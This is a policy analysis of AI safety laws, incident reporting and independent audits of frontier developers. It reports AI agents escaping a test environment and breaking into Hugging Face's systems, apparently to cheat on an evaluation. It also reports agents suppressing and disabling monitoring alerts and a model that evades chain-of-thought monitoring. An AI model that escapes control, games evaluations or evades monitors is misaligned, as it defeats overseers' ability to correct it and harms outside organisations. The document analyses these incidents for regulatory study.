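For loss of control, however, a reader could argue that GPT-6 Astra belongs in either Tier 1 or Tier 2. A model reaches Tier 2 if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including by evading the monitoring of its chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra could evade such monitoring, mostly when testers told it to. In its safety overview of the model, OpenAI added that the risk might largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, and that it had seen no sign of the model hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text. It is unclear whether this counts as "reliably" evading detection, and only OpenAI can say which tier it chose, or whether it chose one.

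This matters because loss of control had just happened. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment. An official reading the GPT-6 Astra card two months later would have found many relevant test results but no overall judgement in the terms OpenAI had set for itself.

OpenAI did not publish tiers, but it is unclear whether that broke the law. Even if OpenAI did not have to publish them, SB 53 still required it to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the risk of a model evading the company's control. OpenAI could argue that its published alignment and monitoring results are such a summary, and a court might agree.

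California sued OpenAI in mid-November 2026 over attacks by the company's experimental agents on outside systems. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. A court has yet to rule on that allegation. The complaint's heading cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53.

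### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and its Responsible Scaling Policy scored highest among the frameworks in SaferAI's study. But shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate document for legal purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes it as significantly thinner than the policy because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

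California could therefore enforce Anthropic's vaguer policy as the company's framework, but not its detailed one. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the detailed policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds.

Accounts differ on why Anthropic made these changes. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky pointed to the pressure that the old policy had put on the staff who judged the models. Gallagher, less generously, thinks the company used the separate legal document to minimise what the law could hold it to.

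Kaplan's argument is serious, because if only the most careful company pauses, the others keep building and the world may end up with the same technology, built by less careful companies. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and that some companies had made such promises depend on what competitors do. But Anthropic's original promise was valuable only because it bound the company when keeping it was expensive. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard policies like this once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not accept a long halt.

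SB 53 would not have prevented the change even if Anthropic had filed its detailed policy with the state, because a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a reason. But if Anthropic falsely claimed to have applied a safeguard against catastrophic risk, it could violate the law's ban on misleading statements, even if it had promised that safeguard only in its voluntary policy.

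### Do binding promises become vaguer?

The suspicion behind all this is that a law binding companies to their own words gives them a reason to choose weaker words.

Suppose a company intends to run a three-week test before every release, but expects to miss it about once in ten releases, perhaps because the test breaks or an urgent security fix cannot wait. If the company promises in its framework to run the test "before every release", a single exception could bring a fine and, probably worse, a public case about a broken safety promise. Promising the test "where practicable" avoids both risks, so even an honest company has good reason to choose that wording.

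Companies also have reasons to be specific, because detailed policies impress customers, staff and the experts who compile indices. A company can satisfy both pressures by writing a detailed document for its reputation and a more cautious one for the law. Anthropic did this in time for SB 53, and OpenAI did it three months after the Midas Project used OpenAI's Preparedness Framework against the company.

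The timing is suggestive, but several facts do not fit the simple version of the theory:

- The vague language came before the law. Stelling and colleagues found it in frameworks that companies had written voluntarily, and some commitments had already weakened without a clear justification.
- Frameworks became fuller as the legal deadlines approached. Google added sections on manipulation, misalignment and internal use, and Meta described its methods for identifying risks in more detail.
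- Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from the policy it had kept separate from SB 53. Competition explains this better than fear of the attorney general does.
- In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported. The request came when the company badly needed to look responsible, and new rules would bind its competitors too. But a company that only wanted fewer duties would not have made it.

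OpenAI's newer framework also adds to the old one by covering manipulation and loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not treat as separate categories. Its four risks are exactly those the EU code requires. The code also calls for measurable tiers, and OpenAI responded by writing tiers for loss of control, though it hedged them heavily. The public document only summarizes what OpenAI must give the AI Office, so the full version may be firmer.

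The evidence best supports the view that companies' promises were already vague before SB 53, and that the law gives them little reason to replace those promises. Companies provide at least some of the content that an outside text specifies, but when the text leaves the content open, they can write only what they are sure they can keep. Testing this properly would require scoring the same companies' frameworks from before and after the law took effect, using the same criteria, and counting how many firm commitments had become conditional.

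Vague wording also weakens the few existing checks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It is much harder for a whistleblower to report that a company wrongly considered a test impracticable than to report that it skipped a test it had promised.

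### Would fixed standards age badly?

The state could remedy this by writing the standards itself. But Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the Trump White House on AI, says SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules is arguably a strength. Like AEI, he thinks the technology changes too fast for them, and he wants the people who build it to take the lead.

The four disputes give his argument some support. As OpenAI read it, its rule for GPT-5.3-Codex depended on an ability that nobody could measure properly. If a legislature had put the same condition into a statute, developers and officials would have had the same problem and no quick way to amend the rule. xAI's limit on lying was precise, but people could still argue about whether it suited a coding model. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reached a similar conclusion in June 2026 when it examined a regulatory blueprint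 from OpenAI. It found that comparable transparency reports and measures of loss of control rely on methods that do not yet exist.

Gallagher accepts that Ball is probably right about who should write technical standards, but objects to leaving the job to the companies that have to meet them. She points to financial accounting in the United States, where an expert non-profit body writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield, an academic, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. An expert body could revise a test in months. But it would have to recruit from a small field in which many of the best people work for the companies, so its independence would need some protection.

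Ball's objection is also much stronger against fixed tests than against fixed questions. California could require every large developer to state which of its own tiers a new model has reached for each risk, or explain why it has not assigned one. It could also require companies to publish any new interpretation of their frameworks before releasing a model that benefits from that interpretation. Neither rule would go out of date when a benchmark does. The first would have required OpenAI to answer the main question about GPT-6 Astra on the day of its release, and the second would have required it to settle the meaning of its autonomy condition before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

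## What do outside checks add to a developer's own report?

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic said that AI had considerably sped up its research, though by less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit evaluator, also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differ. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

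The factor of two is a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR also calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would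 have been more informative than "less than two".

This disagreement is mild, and METR did not accuse Anthropic of lying. The public sentence fairly summarized the company's best guess. But an official who read it would not have known how close the decision was, and could have found out only from someone who had read both versions.

### Eleven weeks with internal data

METR published its review on 5 November 2026 alongside a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic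 gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected. The evaluators did not ask to use the unreleased models, so they relied on Anthropic's scores for those models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main numerical evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how quickly this score rose before and after October 2025.

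| Method | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers the error in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

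Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that including internal data on the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The unreleased models also make it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed, which someone could argue from the released models alone. He notes that METR's own team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so the access seems to have changed some informed minds.

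METR was much less certain about the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that its researchers confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. But one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer may set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days but still wait weeks for a training run. A developer's report that gave only the staff's figure would be truthful but badly mislead anyone interested in the pace of progress.

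### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

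Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said the size of the effect was hard to measure. According to Brinsa, McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

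The terms of METR's work at Anthropic have changed quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked under an older arrangement when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the team's publication terms.

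| METR's work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, published 20 October | The internal risk report | Any part of the review, or all of it; Anthropic removed nothing |
| Acceleration study, published 5 November | Internal data, staff interviews and the private risk report | Any non-public information; Anthropic removed most of the best evidence |
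| Team with employee-like access, announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | Only information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture |

Anthropic removed nothing from the review for which METR saw the least information, even though it could have blocked the whole document. It removed far more from the study for which METR saw the most. Some of this is unavoidable, because the more secrets an evaluator sees, the more a company will want to cut from the published version. A government could avoid the problem by receiving the full version confidentially. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

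Anthropic compares the new arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, but those examiners work for the government and a bank cannot dismiss them. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, although the company has given up its veto and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

So far, METR has both approved of and objected to Anthropic's reports, which makes its reviews more useful than ones whose verdict a reader could predict. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It objected that a staff survey had too few respondents and poorly designed questions, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. In March, by contrast, METR (2026) had found the evidence in Anthropic's report on sabotage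 by Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear.

All of these reviews concern one company that volunteered for them. A developer with more to hide would be less likely to invite a review by METR, so officials cannot infer from the small gap in Anthropic's August report how large the gaps are in other developers' reports. The August gap does show that even a company willing to open its records can leave an important qualification out of its public account.

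### What Anthropic told investors

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that does this in the United States files a registration statement, called Form S-1, which describes the business and its risks. Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's passage on faster research:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
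- On 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It dropped a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The last version came five days after METR published its findings. METR may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic had its own data and had already told investors that it was close. The company wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about the company's expected rate of progress.

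Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The clearest public notice that Anthropic had crossed one of its own safety thresholds was therefore in a document for prospective shareholders.

Companies have a strong reason to be careful in a securities registration statement. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false statement or a misleading omission in a registration statement that has taken effect. They need not prove that the company meant to mislead them, and the company cannot escape liability by showing that it took reasonable care. California's SB 53 is more lenient, because it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

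Investors could also recover far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. Investors cannot recover more than the offering price and would usually recover far less, but even a small fraction of that total would far exceed the maximum penalty for a violation.

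Investors are an imperfect substitute for a safety regulator, though. Securities law protects them from losing money on false information, so a danger to the public matters under that law only if it could also affect a reasonable investor's decision. Many investors would also welcome news that AI is doubling a company's rate of progress, which gives the company a reason to overstate the effect. Courts treat sincere opinions more leniently than false statements of fact, which could help a company whose decision rests on a forecast.

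Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish. Investors and officials therefore know Anthropic's conclusion but cannot check the reasoning behind it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR criticised a company that had given it access. An auditor whose income depends on being rehired next year may be more accommodating. The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

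Gujarat already required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the bill. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under a new system with three main changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
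3. An independent team returned to some plants and repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air. The repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously just under the limit.

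Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. The biggest polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

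Repeat measurements can deter cheating even if the team checks only a minority of readings. Suppose each reading has a one in five chance of being checked. An auditor who falsifies n readings then has a 0.8ⁿ chance of escaping every check, which is 80 per cent for one false reading, 33 per cent for five and 11 per cent for ten.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Its lessons also don't fully apply to AI. An inspector can put a second probe into a chimney and expect a similar reading, while the result of a capability evaluation may depend on the prompts, the tools and how well the tester knows the model. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, argues that repeatable tests and expert evaluators matter alongside access. A second team could check an AI audit only if the first team kept the full test logs and recorded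 which version of the model it used.

### Audit rules so far

Illinois's annual audits, which begin in 2028, follow part of the Gujarat approach by requiring auditors to be financially independent of the company. But the company still chooses the auditor, who may well hope to be rehired the next year.

California approved two audit bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, in September 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes them as creating a state-recognised auditing framework that includes independent verification organisations. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. An earlier version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems. These earlier versions mainly concerned who could act as an auditor, rather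 than which companies must hire one.

The governor's office called the new laws the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. WilmerHale counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia. The governor also signed SB 1119 that month, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, whose operators may have little to do with frontier models.

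The most ambitious proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the House in July. It sorts developers into three tiers, starting at the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold as California's law. The upper two tiers also depend on a company's spending.

| Tier | Size over the previous three years | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
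| Frontier developer | No minimum revenue or spending | None of the outside checks below |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published framework and a yearly audit of whether the company followed it |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | An assessment by a licensed verification organisation as well |

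The spending test would apply to many start-ups that have raised billions but earn too little to count as large in California. The bill also defines critical safety incidents more broadly, to include stolen model weights and loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt, which California's reporting rules mostly don't cover.

A developer would choose its own auditor for the yearly audit, though neither could have a financial interest in the other. The licensed organisations would face more scrutiny. To get a licence from the Commerce Department, an organisation would have to show it was independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. It would lose the licence if those methods became obsolete. It would also lose it if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, though it could keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended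 an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

This gives the organisation a reason to report bad news, as the repeat measurements did in Gujarat. But severe AI accidents are rare, so an organisation could approve weak safeguards for years before an accident exposed the mistake. Random checks of its tests would reveal poor work much sooner.

Under the bill, state attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports. The bill could also replace some state requirements, because the states have provisions that let equivalent federal rules take their place. Illinois has a stricter test for equivalence, which the bill's independent audits would help it meet.

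The FRONTIER Act was still a bill in early December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first, although a member could reintroduce it.

### Objections to compulsory audits

Critics of compulsory audits can fairly object that too few people are qualified to do them. METR needed about 27 person-weeks to study one question at one company. If ten developers each had five questions of that size every year, the work would take about 30 people full-time. An industry spending billions could afford that many, but they would be a large share of a specialised field in which AI companies compete for the same staff. Regulators can save specialists' time by having ordinary auditors check from records whether a promised test took place, and leaving specialists to judge whether the test was any good. The EU's AI Office can appoint outside experts under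 Article 92, but it has to recruit from the same small pool.

Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. The company says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture fits that standard less clearly, because it announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

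The objection about trade secrets is stronger for frontier AI than for most industries. If an audit revealed how Anthropic had made its research faster, competitors could copy the method and bring forward the risks that the audit was meant to control. This is a good reason to limit publication, but a weak one to keep auditors out. Illinois lets a company show its auditor sensitive material on the company's premises, and the FRONTIER Act would require a secure way to submit assessments to the government. An auditor can also tell readers which conclusions rest on evidence they cannot see, as METR did.

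An evaluation firm that earned most of its income from two or three AI companies would be in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors. There are so few developers to audit that losing one client could be disastrous. Developers may reply that evaluators have reputations to lose if they approve a dangerous model. METR's record supports this, but METR is a non-profit that took no fee. A central fund, paid for by all large developers, would let a regulator assign the work at no expense to taxpayers.

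Even a perfectly honest auditor can do little if a framework commits the developer to little. METR's study was informative partly because the evaluators investigated how fast research was moving as well as whether Anthropic had followed its own procedures.

The FRONTIER Act tries to solve this for the largest companies by having licensed organisations judge whether the safeguards are adequate. It requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer forecasts $1 trillion in benefits and a 1 per cent chance of an accident costing $50 billion. The expected loss is only $500 million, so the model passes easily, even though few governments would accept those odds for a chemical plant. The result would also depend heavily on the forecast of benefits, which the developer has an incentive to inflate.

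## What have agencies done with what they received?

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models left the company's test environment and compromised some of the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The California Attorney General's Office said in a later complaint against OpenAI that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the models seemed to be looking for information that would help them cheat in an internal evaluation.

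The incident is a good test of the reporting rules because OpenAI does not dispute that it happened and had duties under both California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The company reported the attack to the EU, while California said its own law did not require a report.

### Who found out, and how

| Who | How they learned | What required someone to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face told the company | Neither of the two AI laws |
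| The public | OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July | Neither of the two AI laws |
| The EU's AI Office | OpenAI reported it | The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents |
| California's OES | No report was due, according to the state | Nothing |
| Organisations affected by this or similar incidents | OpenAI had sent notices to 100 of them by 30 September | Criteria that OpenAI published |
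| California's attorney general | His office investigated from September and then issued a subpoena | The subpoena |

The first row of the table may be the most worrying. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The attorney general alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The deadlines in California and the EU code start only once a developer knows of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can report very late, or never, without missing a deadline.

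Another case took even longer to surface. OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software, in May, and independent security researchers made this public in September, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had also tried to exploit security flaws. Whichever account is right, officials learned of the activity about four months after it happened.

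### The wording that decided it

According to Pho, California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold. SB 53 requires a loss of control to be reported only if it causes "death or bodily injury". The attack did not qualify as catastrophic harm either, because without casualties that category requires more than $1 billion in property damage.

The remaining entry covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. People could reasonably disagree about whether a break-in at another AI company shows that. A later discovery seems to fit the entry better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Incident reports to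 OES are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

When legislators were considering SB 53, a California State Assembly committee analysis described the purpose of incident reporting as ensuring that "severe or high-risk events are tracked and addressed in a timely manner". An attack by hundreds of uncontrolled agents is surely a high-risk event, but the definitions legislators adopted mostly require severe harm to have already happened.

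The EU code, which OpenAI has signed, avoids this problem because its category for serious cybersecurity breaches does not require an injury. The EU therefore received a report about an attack involving a San Francisco company, while California's emergency agency had no right to one.

### Why the EU may not hear about the next one

The European result may have been partly luck. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

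The Act's wording gives a company at least two arguments that it need not report. One is that the agents escaped from a test, and the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

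The argument for covering such a model is fairly good if it is an experimental version of one already on sale, because the Commission's guidelines treat a company's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. The argument is weaker for an entirely new model. It therefore matters which versions are on the EU market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission declined to say which ones are.

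The other argument is about harm. A break-in that exposes some data may cause none of the harms the Act uses to define a serious incident. The code covers such cases, but only for signatories. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI. Anthropic has signed the code and Meta has not, so if the two had nearly identical accidents, only Anthropic would clearly have to report.

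OpenAI seems to read its reporting duty narrowly. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report on RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. The company also did not report a case in which its agents had turned a German-language website into a makeshift discussion forum. Both incidents may well have been too minor to count as serious. But if companies report only their worst accidents, the AI Office will struggle to spot patterns in the smaller ones that precede them.

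### OpenAI asks for a broader law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents, and set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the law.

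OpenAI proposed a narrow definition, which covered conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face attack but not an agent that overwhelmed a hospital's website without reading any data.

By the end of September, OpenAI was using a broader test for its own notices than the definition it had suggested for the law. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI notified third parties if its models had bypassed their security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed their websites or services. OpenAI sent notices to 100 organisations under this test. This showed that a developer can apply the broader definition, and California could adopt it.

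One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the same safeguards. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards. The expense is a better argument against costly security requirements than against incident reports, which cost little to write.

The request came ten days before the Legislature's session ended, and no amendment to the incident definitions was on the public record by early December. In September, Newsom instead ordered state agencies to develop safety plans, and in November he announced further steps.

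Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI could have disputed how much the attack raised that risk.

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* takes the opposite view, favouring SB 53 because disclosure and incident reporting leave room for experimentation and let the state build rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. The principle is sensible, but since July it has supported a wider reporting duty, because models breaking into other companies' systems is now a demonstrated risk.

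### What California had to subpoena

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and announced an investigative subpoena in early October. He wanted more details about the security of the company's models and the risks they pose. According to the complaint he filed on 16 November, his office also wanted details of every incident the company knew about.

None of the routine documents under SB 53 would have given him that list. The quarterly summaries of internal use might have come closest, but they do not have to list what went wrong, and he may not have been able to get them from OES.

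The subpoenas did not produce the full list either. In the complaint, the California Attorney General's Office says that OpenAI supplied some public information, its blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders describing selected incidents. OpenAI had said publicly that it sent notices to 100 organisations, so even if all of those messages were notices, the state had received only some of the notices.

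During the investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these cases may have been trivial, so the number is hard to interpret without knowing what happened each time. But readers of the company's system cards could not have worked it out, and an official who knew it in June might have looked much harder at how OpenAI contained its tests.

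The state wrote this account to persuade a judge, and no court has ruled on it. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had worked constructively with the attorney general and had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. He also objected that the state was singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The other breakouts disclosed that summer support his last point, but they do not excuse withholding incident records.

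Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the practices he calls unsafe. He is relying on laws that apply to all kinds of businesses. SB 53 gives officials no general power to order better safeguards.

Employees could also provide information, but they take a risk if they speak to the wrong person. Duball cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the employees had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research during their reviews of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover reports to outside evaluators.

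### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office used its new powers to demand information three weeks after it received them. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, dates the requests to 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had sent them that week. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) gives the date as 1 September, but that is when the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing.

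Virkkunen described two sets of requests. The first went to some developers of the most advanced models, whom she did not name. The Commission wanted to know:

- how they protect their models, physically and digitally, from theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

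The Commission sent the second set, which concerned copyright, to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. Officials could easily see who had not published a summary, because the Act requires one from every developer, but they could not find unreported safety incidents by checking companies' websites.

Virkkunen said in August that some developers had received no safety request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. In October, at a conference in Dublin, she again described requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. These were probably the same requests, since the subjects match those from August. Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and linked the requests to their summer incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI,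 Anthropic* (2026).

Euronews also reported that the AI Office sent the requests after it found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. This is some of the best public evidence of how officials judge what developers send them. It is unclear whether those documents included the Model Reports required by the code. If they did, the most detailed document the code requires lacked basic information about security and outside testing. If the companies volunteered only blog posts and incident accounts, the finding is less surprising.

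Officials followed the requests with blunt public warnings. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP, in remarks quoted by Cornelißen, that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. No fine, recall or published finding had followed by early December. The companies need time to answer and the Commission needs time to check, so this is not necessarily a sign of weakness. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission must also send a second before it can fine the company for not responding.

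### Who reads the filings

OES mainly prepares California for wildfires, earthquakes and floods, although it also runs the state's cybersecurity centre. It is used to handling urgent reports from many sources, but judging whether a model deceived its developer requires different skills. The number of OES staff working on frontier AI is not public. One appears to be Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's November report on SB 53 while at Oxford and has since joined OES. Two others listed on the report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Dean Ball, have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives some idea of the competition for expertise.

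The AI Office is larger, with about 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on research funding, innovation policy and other subjects instead of supervising models. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Mätzler adds that the Office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models. These channels could matter as much as extra staff, because outsiders discovered the RubyGems incident and Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did.

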